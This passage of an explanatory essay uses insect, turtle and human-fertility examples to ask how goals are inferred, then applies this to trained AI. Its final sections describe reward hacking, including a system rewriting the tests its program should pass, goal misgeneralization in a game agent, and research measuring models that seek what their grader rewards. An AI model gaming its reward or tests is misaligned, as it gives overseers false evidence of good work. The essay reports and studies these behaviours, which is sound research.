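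The researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road, each one metre by two, and changed their order at random. They then counted how many mayflies landed on a ten-centimetre square of each sheet in 30 seconds, and repeated the count through the evening. The totals for three evenings were:

| Species and number of counts | Shiny black plastic | Other sheets |
|---|---|---|
| *Rhithrogena semicolorata*, 14 counts | 530 | Shiny white plastic 10, aluminium foil 4 |
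| *Rhithrogena semicolorata*, 10 counts | 217 | Slightly shiny black cloth 38, matt white cloth 3 |
| *Epeorus silvicola*, 5 counts | 241 | Matt black cloth 1, matt white cloth 0 |

Kriska and colleagues conclude that mayflies find water by its horizontally polarized reflection. The black plastic strongly polarized the light it reflected, while the slightly shiny cloth polarized it weakly and attracted a few mayflies. Shiny foil and matt black cloth did not attract them, so neither shine nor darkness was enough. Warmth does not explain the choice either, because the researchers measured no difference in temperature between the sheets.

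If they are right, removing the polarization should stop the behaviour even if the surface otherwise changes little. Solar panels can be used to test this because they also attract egg-laying water insects. *Solar panels can attract breeding water insects* (2010) reports that a white grid, which breaks up the polarized reflection, makes mayflies and other aquatic insects far less likely to lay eggs on a panel. The grid reduces the panel's performance by about 1.8%, according to Enviweb. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* reports that, in field experiments with horseflies and a mayfly, panel covers textured like rose petals were almost unattractive to the insects.

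Newly hatched sea turtles usually emerge from the sand at night and use light to find the sea. *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County* explains that they crawl towards light of short wavelengths, such as blue-green, and away from tall dark shapes such as dunes. This behaviour leads them to the water on a natural beach, but where there are artificial lights they may crawl to a road or a car park.

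Lamps also attract hatchlings that have already reached the sea. In *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit*, researchers attached acoustic transmitters to 40 green turtle hatchlings and tracked them with 36 underwater receivers. Twenty of the hatchlings swam under artificial light, and 88% of their tracks headed towards it. These hatchlings spent an average of 19.5 minutes in the tracking area, compared with 15.8 minutes for the others. The longer stay probably gives predators more time to catch them.

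These hatchlings were already in the water, so "reach the sea" cannot fully describe their goal. The goal could have been "go towards the light", or "reach the open ocean" if they mistook the lamp for the bright horizon.

### Supernormal stimuli and ecological traps

Some artificial objects attract animals more strongly than the natural objects they resemble. Niko Tinbergen studied these supernormal stimuli. For example, an oystercatcher tries to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of its own. Gwynne gave a possible reason for such preferences in Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* (2011). Male jewel beetles evolved to prefer the largest brown females because larger females have more eggs. No female was ever as big as a stubby beer bottle, so males with no upper limit on their preference did just as well as males with one.

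A supernormal stimulus is a copy that an animal prefers to the original. The animal must be detecting some difference between the two, and that difference attracts it to the object that does nothing for its reproduction. This is more informative than an ordinary mistake, in which the animal may be unable to tell them apart. It is uncertain whether the stubby is supernormal in this sense. Gwynne and Rentz proposed that it was, but six males on four bottles do not show that a male would choose a bottle over a female. *How urbanization affects sexual communication* describes the proposal as speculation.

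Ecologists have thought harder about what such a claim requires, because they want to know whether human changes to the landscape are leading animals to settle in bad habitats. *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (Robertson and Hutto, 2006) defines an ecological trap as a habitat that an animal prefers even though it is worse for survival or reproduction than others the animal could have chosen. The wider term "evolutionary trap", which Martin Schlaepfer and colleagues introduced in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, covers any behaviour that relies on a cue which no longer goes with a good outcome. The beetles' attraction to bottles falls under the wider term because a bottle is not a habitat.

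Suppose a bird chooses where to nest by the density of shrubs. People could create a trap by planting shrubs in a poor area, which makes it more attractive without making it better. They could also leave the shrubs alone and kill the insects that the bird feeds to its young, or they could both plant shrubs and kill insects. If the poor area then looks better than the good one, Robertson and Hutto call it a severe trap. If the two look equally good, they call it an equal-preference trap, and some birds will still settle in the poor area.

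To establish a trap, a study has to show three things:

- The animals prefer one habitat, or like both equally.
- Some reasonable measure of fitness, such as survival or the number of young, differs between the habitats.
- Fitness is lower in the preferred habitat, or in one of the two that they like equally.

Robertson and Hutto found 45 papers that claimed to have found a trap or that others had cited as doing so. Only five met all three requirements. The main difficulty was measuring preference, which only eight papers did reasonably well. Eighteen relied on the density of animals or nests, but a crowded habitat may be full of animals that stronger rivals have driven out of a better one. *Detecting ecological traps in human‐altered landscapes* uses the order of settlement to distinguish preference from displacement in thick-billed longspurs, small birds that nest in both prairie and crop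 fields. If the birds move into the crops only after the prairie has filled up, they prefer the prairie, so the crops are not a trap.

One of the five successful studies found that blackcaps, which are songbirds, settled in a plantation of foreign trees before they settled in natural forest, although more of their nests failed in the plantation. Another was the mayfly study, which Robertson and Hutto count as strong evidence of a severe trap. Every egg laid on the road was lost, so laying there clearly reduces fitness. The evidence that mayflies prefer asphalt to water is less direct, because none of the test sheets was water.

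These requirements matter for inferring goals as well as for conservation. We need to measure preference to know that the animal was aiming at the bad option, and fitness to know that this aim no longer serves its reproductive interests. The 2010 study of solar panels measured attraction but not its effect on reproduction, as Enviweb points out. *Impacts of artificial light at night in marine ecosystems* notes that the long-term effect of turtle deaths caused by lighting is hard to measure, partly because turtles mature slowly.

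### A wrong goal or a wrong belief

A male that mounts a bottle may want something large, brown and shiny, or it may want a female and have mistaken the bottle for one. In the first case the male has the wrong goal, in the sense that pursuing it no longer leads to offspring, and in the second it has a wrong belief. Its behaviour towards the bottle is the same in both cases. The prediction in the table above that a male seeking a female would fly on holds only if the male can recognize a bottle. The experiments show which cue triggers the behaviour, but not that the animal wants the cue, just as a frog's snap at a pellet doesn't show that it wants pellets.

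New information can show whether an animal has a wrong belief or a wrong goal. An animal with a wrong belief should change its behaviour when it gets evidence that the belief is false, while an animal with a wrong goal has no reason to. People who keep eating chocolate after learning what it does to them fit the second case, and people who use contraception are a clearer example because they know exactly what it does. We cannot tell a beetle that it is on a bottle, but it might find out by experience.

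The northern quoll, a small Australian marsupial, can do something like this. Cane toads are poisonous, and a large one can kill a quoll. According to *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019), quolls that survive eating a small toad go on to avoid large ones. So a quoll wants food that does not make it sick, or something that such food helps it get, rather than simply anything that looks like a toad, and it had mistaken toads for safe food.

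Learning can also lead us to infer the wrong goal. Gannets and other seabirds learn to follow fishing boats and eat discarded fish, though the same review reports that this food is unsuitable for their chicks. The birds' ample experience with the boats strengthens the habit, because each trip rewards the adult with a meal. Their learning evidently responds much more to food for themselves than to the growth of their young.

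In both cases, learning shows only which outcome caused the change in behaviour. The quoll may avoid toads because it dislikes nausea. We would need another experiment, with a poison that causes no nausea, to find out whether it cares about anything beyond avoiding nausea.

A failure to learn is harder to interpret. To learn, an animal has to notice a cue, respond to it, experience the outcome and connect the two, and many traps break this sequence. Some kill the animal at its first mistake, while others involve a choice it makes only once or an outcome it never sees. A frog that lays its eggs in a pond and leaves will not find out that the pond dried up. Adult mayflies die too soon to find out what happens to eggs on asphalt, and a hatchling that crawls to a car park seldom gets a second try. We can therefore infer almost nothing from their persistence about whether they have a wrong goal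 or a wrong belief.

Female mayflies touch the asphalt several times before they lay their eggs. If they wanted water, we might expect them to notice that the road is dry, but we would first have to know that they can feel the difference. Males also touch the road, and Kriska and colleagues cite the explanation that males touch water to drink or to judge their height above it.

The beetles had more opportunity to notice their mistake, since a stubby is hard and motionless, yet the males stayed on it until somebody pulled them off. This weakens the idea that they were looking for a female and would have left once they discovered the bottle was not one. It does not refute the idea, because a beetle may have no way to revise its first impression. There may also be no answer to whether the beetle had a false belief or a different goal. If the sight of shiny brown only triggers mounting, then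 the beetle's signal is like the frog's, and nothing in the animal corresponds to a belief as distinct from a goal.

Populations can escape traps by evolving as well as by learning. If some males had an inherited tendency to ignore glass, and they left more offspring, later generations would mount fewer bottles. But according to *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change*, natural selection is often too slow to keep up with the changes people make. Evolved recovery would also be weaker evidence about goals than learning is. When a quoll changes its behaviour after a bad meal, something in that quoll must have registered the meal, but a beetle population can change because the males that mounted bottles left fewer sons, without any beetle registering anything. Selection might have made the males better at recognizing females,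 which corrects a belief, or it might have narrowed the range of things they find attractive, which replaces a goal. We would have to test the descendants to find out which, for example with a more convincing copy of a female.

The jewel beetles do not seem to have recovered in either way. WGBH says brewers removed the bumps to protect the beetles, but Gwynne told Live Science that this had never been confirmed. Newer bottles are mostly darker and lack the bumps, and Mitchell reports that there are now few bottles in the park. The males that turned to orange safety equipment were probably following much the same rule as before.

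### Choosing the ancestral environment

When a biologist explains an animal's harmful behaviour by mismatch, they can nearly always imagine a past environment in which the same behaviour would have helped. If the only evidence for that environment is the behaviour being explained, no behaviour could count against the explanation, and the biologist can attribute any goal to the animal by choosing a suitable past. Defenders of fitness maximization faced the same difficulty in saying what organisms "expect".

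The risk is small when the old environment still exists next to the new one. The creek runs a few metres from the asphalt road, and dark beaches remain for comparison with lit ones, so researchers can observe what the behaviour achieves in the old conditions instead of guessing. Under Robertson and Hutto's requirements, a study must make this comparison by measuring fitness in the alternative habitat too. Human tastes are harder to study this way because nobody can measure how a sweet tooth affected the number of children people had in the Pleistocene. Researchers must reconstruct the conditions from evidence such as fossils and the lives of present-day foragers.

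Another safeguard is to use the explanation to predict something other than the observations that suggested it. The idea that mayflies look for polarized light came from observations at roads and plastic sheets, and it correctly implied that a white grid would protect them from solar panels. Franklin and colleagues' prediction that gloss would attract beetles only in sunshine came from the physics of reflection, and could easily have failed.

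There may also be no mismatch at all. Robertson and Hutto point out that a choice which lowers survival or reproduction in one season may still be the best policy over many seasons, if conditions vary. A good policy can also include some mistakes. Gwynne notes that sperm takes little to produce, so a male loses little by occasionally mating with the wrong thing. A male that inspected every brown object carefully might lose more by letting faster rivals reach females first than it gained by avoiding errors. If so, males would have occasionally mounted shiny seed pods long before there were bottles, and some mistaken matings would be a normal consequence of the rule that selection favoured. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know how often males make such mistakes where there is no litter, and how many matings they lose as a result.

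## Falling birth rates: whether people have departed from an evolutionary goal

A couple who use condoms have not mistaken one thing for another, as a beetle may have when it tries to mate with a bottle. As far as anyone knows, only humans can understand what fitness is, so only they can decide not to pursue it. Many people could now feed and house far more children than they have. Whether they have abandoned a goal that natural selection gave them depends on what we take that goal to have been.

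### How many children people have

Demographers usually report the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if, at each age, she had them at the current rate for women of that age. The United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2025) put the global rate at 2.2 in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990 and 4.8 in 1970. Where few people die young, each generation replaces itself at a rate of about 2.1. More than two-thirds of humanity live in countries below that level, including India, China, the United States, Brazil and Russia. China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine are below 1.0.

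Adserà's *The global fertility decline* gives a fertility rate of around 0.7 children per woman for South Korea and between 1.1 and 1.2 for Spain. At the other extreme, women in Chad, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have about six children each, according to UN figures reported in Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025).

The UN expects the global fertility rate to fall to 2.1 births per woman in 2050, while Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think that humanity is probably below replacement already. The two views are closer than they sound. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the current global rate at 2.25, and IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) reports that the two economists put the global replacement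 level nearer 2.20 than 2.1, because more children die in poor countries.

Richer societies have generally had fewer children. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore recounts that the wealthier classes led the fall in births in the first countries to industrialize, and that the same relationship held between countries in the twentieth century. We would expect the reverse from an animal that turned food into offspring. The relationship may now be weakening. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick find that most of the recent fall has taken place outside the rich countries, and among women with less money and schooling. They expect that within countries the rich will come to have more children than the poor, though even the richest groups they describe would stay below replacement.

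### Whether small families leave more descendants

A small family might still maximize fitness. The ornithologist David Lack argued in the 1940s that birds lay the number of eggs that leads to the most surviving young. This may be fewer than they could lay, because chicks in a crowded nest go hungry. Human parents might similarly leave more descendants by having two children and educating them well, if those children then had large families.

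Having fewer children leads to more grandchildren only if those children have many more children themselves. If a couple has four children who each have two, the couple has eight grandchildren. A couple with two children would have more grandchildren only if each child had more than four. Better health, wealth or education for the children of small families isn't enough unless it leads them to have that many children.

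Hillard Kaplan and colleagues tested in 1995 whether men who have fewer children end up with more grandchildren, using a representative sample of 7,107 men living in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Children from larger families had less education and lower incomes, but this did not reduce their own fertility nearly enough to make up for there being more of them. The men with the most children also had the most grandchildren, and most men had far fewer children than would have maximized their number of grandchildren.

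Counting only as far as grandchildren may miss later effects, since wealth can pass down a family for longer than that. In 2012 Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson published a study of about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, whose descendants they could follow in official records. Having few children improved the descendants' social and economic position across four generations, most of all in families that were already well off. But it did not increase the number of descendants, and the number of children a person had strongly predicted how many descendants they had later.

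Both studies compare people who chose their own family sizes, which can hide a trade-off between having more children and doing more for each one. Parents with more money can do both, so large families may look less harmful to children's prospects than they would be for a typical couple. The Swedish study partly addresses this by accounting for social position, and small families did not lead to more descendants even among people in the highest positions.

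A defender could still argue that wealth helps families survive rare disasters, a benefit that four generations in Sweden without one would not reveal. A lineage with three surviving children per person has 81 members in the fourth generation (ignoring the other parent's share), and one with two has 16. To catch up, members of the smaller lineage would have to be about five times as likely to survive the disaster. Great famines and epidemics may sometimes have favoured the rich by that much, but they would have to come every few generations for having two children to leave more descendants than having three.

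### Why people have fewer children

Part of the fall can be explained without supposing that people's goals changed. The economist Vogl lists falling mortality among the main causes that researchers have debated, along with cultural diffusion, social and economic change, and access to family planning. If a third of children die young, a couple needs six births to raise four adults, but four births are enough if nearly all survive. A couple who wanted a certain number of grown children would therefore have fewer births as medicine improved. Falling mortality cannot explain why so many couples now stop at one or two, or have none.

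One explanation is that selection gave people a desire for sex because sex led to children. Contraception now lets people satisfy that desire without having children. Something similar may have happened with the desire for status. In many past societies, high-ranking people probably raised more children, but a career now takes up years in which people could be having them. Like the dislike of bitter leaves in the example based on Rayo and Robson's model, both desires remain although their connection with offspring has weakened.

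A desire for sex alone does not explain the results from Albuquerque and Sweden, where parents with small families evidently benefited their children. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that parents evolved to keep investing in a child as long as this improved the child's abilities. Among foragers, extra help soon stops making much difference, so parents do better to have another child. In a modern economy, another year of schooling keeps raising a child's income, so parents continue to spend on the children they have. In the terms used for foraging bees, these parents are maximizing a currency, their children's success, that no longer correlates with fitness.

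Having found that none of the usual explanations fits the pattern across countries, Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick speculate that societies built around large organizations and formal qualifications make it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Because people have children in whole numbers, a modest change in their circumstances can have a large effect on the average. Imagine 100 women of whom 10 have no children, 20 have one, 50 have two and 20 have three, an average of 1.8. If half of the women had one child fewer, the average would be 1.3.

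People also copy one another. *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026) finds that, at a given income, a country is more likely to begin its decline in fertility if geographically or culturally close countries have already done so. Later declines have also been faster than earlier ones. Costs alone do not easily explain these patterns, though neighbouring countries may share economic conditions that income does not capture. If ideas about the proper size of a family spread between people, a couple's decision to have two children may depend more on what their friends do than on any inherited desire for a particular number.

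These explanations can all be partly true, but they have different implications for what people want. If birth rates have fallen mainly because people have to give up more to have children, they may want children as much as ever. UN DESA reports that people in low-fertility countries tend to have fewer children than they desire and remain childless more often than they intended. The birth rate in those countries therefore tends to understate how many children people want. In high-fertility countries it often overstates this, because many women there have pregnancies they wanted to avoid.

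### Selection on fertility continues

When most children survive, nearly all the variation in how many descendants people leave comes from how many children they have. If genes influence that number at all, some variants must be spreading at the expense of others. The Swedish result supports measuring reproductive success by the number of children, since that number predicted later descendants so well.

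Jonathan Beauchamp looked for such selection in 2016 among Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. He used polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. People whose scores predicted more education had slightly fewer children. Beauchamp estimated that this was lowering the genetic tendency towards education by about a month and a half of schooling per generation, much less than the rise in actual schooling. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues reported a similar result from Iceland, where the average score for education fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade among 129,808 people born between 1910 and 1990. People with higher scores tended to have children later and to have fewer of them, even among those with the same amount of education.

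At that rate, the score would take a thousand years to fall by one standard deviation. These studies also show only that variants which happen to delay childbearing in twentieth-century conditions are becoming slightly rarer, not that anyone is evolving a desire for fitness. The variants may have had no such effect in a society without universities, and might have the opposite effect in a future society where educated people have larger families, as Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect.

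Selection might eventually raise birth rates again. Suppose that 1% of a population have three surviving children per couple, the rest have one and a half, and all children follow their parents' pattern. The ratio of the first group to the second doubles every generation, so the first group is in the majority after seven generations. By then the whole population has shrunk to less than a third of its original size and has begun to grow again. Real children often do not follow their parents' pattern, whether it came from genes or from religion, so a recovery would be slower and might not happen. If it did, the cause would probably be a stronger liking for babies or a weaker liking for whatever competes with them, just as the beetles might one day evolve to ignore glass.

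### What people would give up for their genes

AI safety researchers have argued at length about whether falling birth rates amount to a failure of natural selection, because some of them use natural selection as an analogy for training an AI system. One of them, Nate Soares, argued that although apes were selected for inclusive fitness, the resulting humans do not think about how to increase it and instead invented condoms. Jacob Cannell quotes and attacks this argument in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*.

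The case for Soares's view rests partly on thought experiments. In one, a surgeon offers to replace your enjoyment of music and landscapes with a mechanism that does everything the enjoyment did for your ancestors' reproduction, but better. In another, you could die today and be replaced by a being devoted entirely to spreading your genes. Someone whose goal was fitness would gladly accept both offers, but most people would be horrified. Most parents would also keep loving a child who somehow came to live without DNA. People care about love, friendship, fun and their actual children, and would not trade these for more copies of their genes.

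People's answers to such strange questions don't always predict what they would do, but sperm and egg donation offers a real choice of the same kind. In the comments on Cannell's post, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, points out that people who understand fitness, and know that donating would increase theirs, often don't donate. Men don't pay their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor, as they might if they wanted above all to spread their genes.

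Donation is a useful test because it separates aims that an ordinary family serves together:

| | Aim: enjoy sex | Aim: raise children | Aim: leave more copies of one's genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having sex with contraception | A reason to do it | No reason | A reason to avoid it |
| Adopting an unrelated child | No reason | A reason to do it | A reason to avoid it |
| Donating sperm or eggs | No reason | No reason | A reason to do it |

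Many people do the first of these things and some do the second, but few of those who could do the third are interested in it. A man may decline to donate because he dislikes the idea of having children he will never meet, but he would object to that only if he wanted a relationship with them and not just for them to exist.

Cannell replies that people do want reproductive success, even if they don't express it in the language of modern biology. Nobles cared about their bloodlines, and an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of children and kin was pursuing something close to inclusive fitness a few thousand years before anyone defined it. This is a fair point about how we describe desires, since a person can want water without having heard of hydrogen. But the Sumerian's desire could also be described as a desire for a flourishing family, and there were no sperm banks to offer a choice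 between the two. Where sperm banks exist, most people's behaviour fits the desire for a family much better. Byrnes accepts that somebody probably does want to maximize inclusive fitness and knows what it is.

### Whether fitness was ever the target

Kaj Sotala objects to an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that fitness was the target of selection. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala imagines breeding moths for a light colour. The breeder starts with 100 moths, in which 60% of the copies of a colour gene are the light variant and 40% are the dark one. All the moths with two light copies breed, as do three-quarters of those with one of each and half of those with two dark copies. In the next generation, 67.5% of the copies are light. If each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, each original light copy leaves 45 copies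 on average, and each dark copy leaves 32.5.

These numbers are the fitnesses of the two variants. They measure how strongly the breeder favoured light moths, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was trying to produce fit ones. Sotala argues that the same is true when birds do the selecting. In sooty English cities, birds caught the pale moths and spared the dark ones, and when the air became cleaner the advantage reversed. Selection favoured one colour and then the other, and "fitness" was our name for whichever was winning. The philosophical paper *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) reaches a similar view. It examines four definitions of fitness and argues that on each of them fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, so one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

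A reader replied in the comments that the breeder differs from the birds because the breeder could have preferred dark moths, which would have made dark moths the fit ones. In the wild, the colour that spread was whichever helped moths survive and reproduce in the conditions of the time. If we know that soot has darkened the trees, we can predict how the moths will change. So "selection optimizes for fitness" is loose, but it summarizes a regularity that a list of colours would leave out.

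The reply seems right as far as it goes. Like Sober's comparison with life expectancy, it treats fitness as a summary that is useful for prediction and not a further cause. But the regularity concerns which variants spread. It does not show what the moths want, and Sotala's critic does not claim that it does. In a later comment, Sotala accepts that a drive will go on operating when its effects on fitness have changed, but rejects the stronger claim that people now do things entirely unconnected with what selection favoured in them.

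Much of human life supports Sotala here. Selection favoured people who cared for their children, and most parents still do. In a 2022 survey that Sotala cites, 78% of people either had children or wanted them. People have also long limited the size of their families. Sotala quotes anthropologists who found that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, got rid of about a fifth of their children, and that among the Ayoreo of Bolivia 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers, who have to carry their infants from camp to camp, want fewer children than farmers, whose children can soon work. Sotala suggests that people have always weighed children against other things, and that modern life makes children a burden, as foraging does.

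This history is weaker evidence than it looks. A mother who tries to carry two small children through the forest may lose both, so killing a newborn can leave her with more surviving children. Foragers with small families may therefore have had nearly as many surviving children as they could, whereas the studies in Albuquerque and Sweden did not find this for modern small families. Forager populations that lasted for thousands of years must also have roughly replaced themselves. A fertility rate of 0.7 in a country where almost every child survives is far below replacement, so it is not a return to the foragers' way of life, even if parents weigh the same considerations. The desires can be old, as Sotala says, even if their effect on reproduction has changed a great deal, as the critic says.

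### Success by numbers

Cannell thinks humans are an enormous success by the only measure relevant to evolution, whatever goes on in their heads. There are more than ten thousand times as many humans as we would expect of a typical great ape species. If the growth of intelligence had defeated natural selection, Cannell argues, we would expect people to have become too clever to reproduce and died out, and we might find ruins left by earlier species that had done the same.

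The choice of score is open to dispute. A tiny ocean bacterium called *Pelagibacter* far outnumbers us, and cattle exceed us in total body mass because, as a commenter on Cannell's post observes, we breed them for food. Other commenters make the more serious objection that selection within a species favours variants that become more common relative to their rivals, not variants that make the species more numerous. Suppose that people without a certain gene have two surviving children each, and that the first carriers have 2.2. As the gene spreads, it reduces the number of surviving children everyone has, but carriers always have 10% more than non-carriers. The gene will take over the population even if, by the time everyone has it, they are all down to 1.8 children and the population is shrinking. Cannell answers that species with such genes tend to die out and be replaced by others. This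 does happen, but selection between species is much slower than selection within them, and usually too weak to stop the gene.

Humanity's survival is also poor evidence that it was likely to survive, as Cannell partly concedes, because anyone who asks the question belongs to a species that has not yet died out. Current population figures also describe only the present. The UN expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, while Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. If the world's fertility rate fell to 1.3 and stayed there, each generation would be about 62% as large as the one before, and after ten generations there would be fewer than one person for every hundred alive today.

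Byrnes agrees with Cannell that human reproduction has so far been far from a catastrophic failure, but treats this as separate from the original claim, which was that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that want another. That claim is about what people want, and the size of the population doesn't settle it, because organisms such as wheat can multiply without wanting anything.

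A still more generous view of humanity takes natural selection in its broadest sense, as favouring whatever comes into existence and lasts, including ideas, tools and rocks as well as genes. People may be poor at multiplying their DNA, but they could one day spread to other stars, which by this standard would make them one of the most successful things to have existed. It would be strange to say that they have abandoned the goal of natural selection when they might fulfil it better than any other creature has.

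Byrnes's answer applies to every attempt to identify evolution's goal. We would expect the same history of life so far whether selection favoured copies of physical DNA, copies of the same information in any form (including a computer simulation), or simply things that last. If people someday move their minds into computers, they will score zero on the first description and very highly on the others. We cannot tell from the past which description is correct, because until now nothing has separated them. Philosophers had the same problem with the frog, since every fly it saw was also a small dark moving thing.

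Whether a family has departed from an evolutionary goal depends on which goal is meant. Suppose a couple have two children, could afford four, and use contraception from then on. If the goals were to enjoy sex and have children to love, they have achieved both. If the goal was to have as many descendants as possible, they have deliberately given it up. If it was to make their genes more common, the answer depends on how many children other people have. Two children are nearly three times the average in South Korea and a third of the average in Chad. The couple need not know either figure, and their great-great-grandparents, who may have had ten children, were probably not trying to beat an average either.

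## Trained AI systems: which goal a reward produces

A modern AI system is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. Instead of setting these values by hand, developers use a training procedure that changes them step by step to improve the network's score. Suppose a company trains a network to write software and rewards it each time its program passes a set of automatic tests. By the end of training, its programs nearly always pass. The network may be aiming to solve the user's problem, to make the tests pass, or to do whatever the scoring process rewards, or it may have no aim. As with the honey, the history is consistent with every answer, because programs that solved the problem usually passed the tests and earned the reward.

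Developers know exactly what they rewarded, whereas biologists have to work out what selection favoured in an animal. But knowing the reward doesn't tell developers what the network pursues. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues point out that every AI system is optimized for something but may not itself optimize for anything. Training searches for parameters that let a network label photographs with few errors, but the network can then label each photograph without searching for anything. Training could also produce a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training procedure the base optimizer. The problem of inner alignment is to make the mesa-optimizer's objective match the base optimizer's. In the terms used for animals,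 a mesa-optimizer has a represented goal, and the photograph labeller has at most an as-if goal.

### The argument from evolution

Hubinger and colleagues use the human mind as an example from nature. Natural selection selected our ancestors for fitness and produced people who plan ahead, but mostly for food, comfort, status, love and children. If selection for one quantity can produce an agent that pursues others, a developer who rewards a network for passing tests cannot assume that it will pursue either passing tests or solving problems.

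In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training an AI to natural selection. Selection gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet food supplied energy, but people then invented sucralose, which is sweet and supplies almost none. Someone who knew only what selection had favoured could hardly have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect that a very capable AI would want things nobody intended and get them in ways that did not exist during its training, with fatal results for humanity.

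A few clear examples are enough to support the modest conclusion that a reward and the resulting goal can differ. People's reluctance to donate sperm is one such example, however the wider dispute about birth rates is resolved. The stronger conclusion also requires an AI's unintended goals to be hard to predict and dangerous, and the differences between natural selection and training matter more to that conclusion.

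Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes a related use of the comparison, the prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly advance far faster than its training, as human civilization advanced far faster than genetic change. Pope argues that learning is divided up differently in evolution and in training. The animals of one generation together take many billions of small learning steps, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. Selection changes only the genes, which set up the brain and its reward circuitry. Human abilities grew rapidly once people began to pass on what they had learned. Training was never limited by such losses, because it directly adjusts the parameters that produce the network's behaviour, and each step starts from what the network has already learned.

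Pope's distinction also applies to goals. Selection can affect what a person eats only through inherited tastes, while training can correct each kind of behaviour as it appears. A trained network is therefore more like one person who has learned from many rewards than like a species. This weakens the comparison with evolution, but a network might still acquire aims that outlast their original rewards, since people do so within a lifetime. Someone who fished for years to feed a family may keep fishing for pleasure when there is plenty to eat.

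*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence* objects that Pope's standard of evidence is too strict. Pope attributes the leap in human abilities to a particular mechanism, finds that the mechanism does not carry over to AI, and concludes that evolution should not count as evidence. The response argues that this standard would also rule out most arguments that predict one case from similar ones. That seems right, but a known difference in mechanism should still make us trust the comparison less. Human evolution is also a single case, and experiments on trained networks can now test the claim about goals directly.

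Another difference is that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents, first learn to predict a vast amount of human writing. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that they therefore need concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, which makes these concepts likelier to shape what the models later aim at. The essay accepts that a system can understand a concept without caring about it, as most people who understand inclusive fitness do. But people learned about inclusive fitness long after they had acquired their desires, so selection could not have given our ancestors a desire that depended on that concept. Training can build on concepts the network already has, though these unfortunately include the concepts of a test, a grader and a way to cheat.

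Developers can also choose the training data, retrain a network that misbehaves, and to some extent look inside it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude Fable 5 had different internal representations for training environments that were easy to exploit and ones that were not. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of its grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. Nobody could do this to an ancestral human. Retraining is of limited help, though, because it acts on behaviour, and a network with the wrong goal may behave well as long as the right and wrong goals lead to the same acts.

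### The agent that ran past the coin

Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this problem in 2022 with a simple video game. Their agent ran and jumped through a level and received a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent tended to ignore it and run to the end. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as having learned to run rightward, not to seek the coin.

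Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal other than the one its training was meant to instil. The agent kept its skill: it crossed the level as well as ever and did not start falling into pits. In training, the coin had always been at the end of the level, just as shiny brown wing cases had always gone with female beetles. Moving the coin broke that link, as the beer bottle did for the beetles. The experiment does not distinguish the goal "run right" from the goal "reach the far wall". Testing that would require a level that doubled back on itself.

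The developers of this game wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it only for doing so, so a better reward would not have prevented the failure. Reward hacking is a different failure, in which the system exploits a flaw in the reward, for instance by rewriting the tests that its program should pass. Training then favours the unwanted behaviour, which a developer could prevent with a perfect reward.

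### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Researchers can give a language model a false belief and see whether its behaviour changes. This test is more informative than moving a coin, and they cannot do it with a beetle.

Højmark and colleagues studied how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, a tendency they call reward-seeking. They could not rely on telling the model what the grader prefers, because a capable model may suspect a test. In one such attempt, a model sided with users over the grader because it expected graders to reward that choice. The researchers instead trained models further on thousands of invented news articles, memos and textbooks that presented such preferences as fact. In some documents, the automatic grader preferred one harmless style of computer code, while in others a different party, such as the users, preferred the opposite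 style. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the model could not just imitate what it had read.

A second copy of the model read documents with the two preferences swapped. The measure of reward-seeking is

*R*(grader prefers *f*, users prefer not-*f*) − *R*(grader prefers not-*f*, users prefer *f*),

where *R* is how often a copy's code has the feature *f*. If the first copy uses *f* in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Setting two parties against each other is essential. A model that has learned only that the grader likes *f* might guess that users like it too, and then use *f* to please the users. When Højmark and colleagues tried this simpler version on models that they had trained to please a known party, it failed to identify the party.

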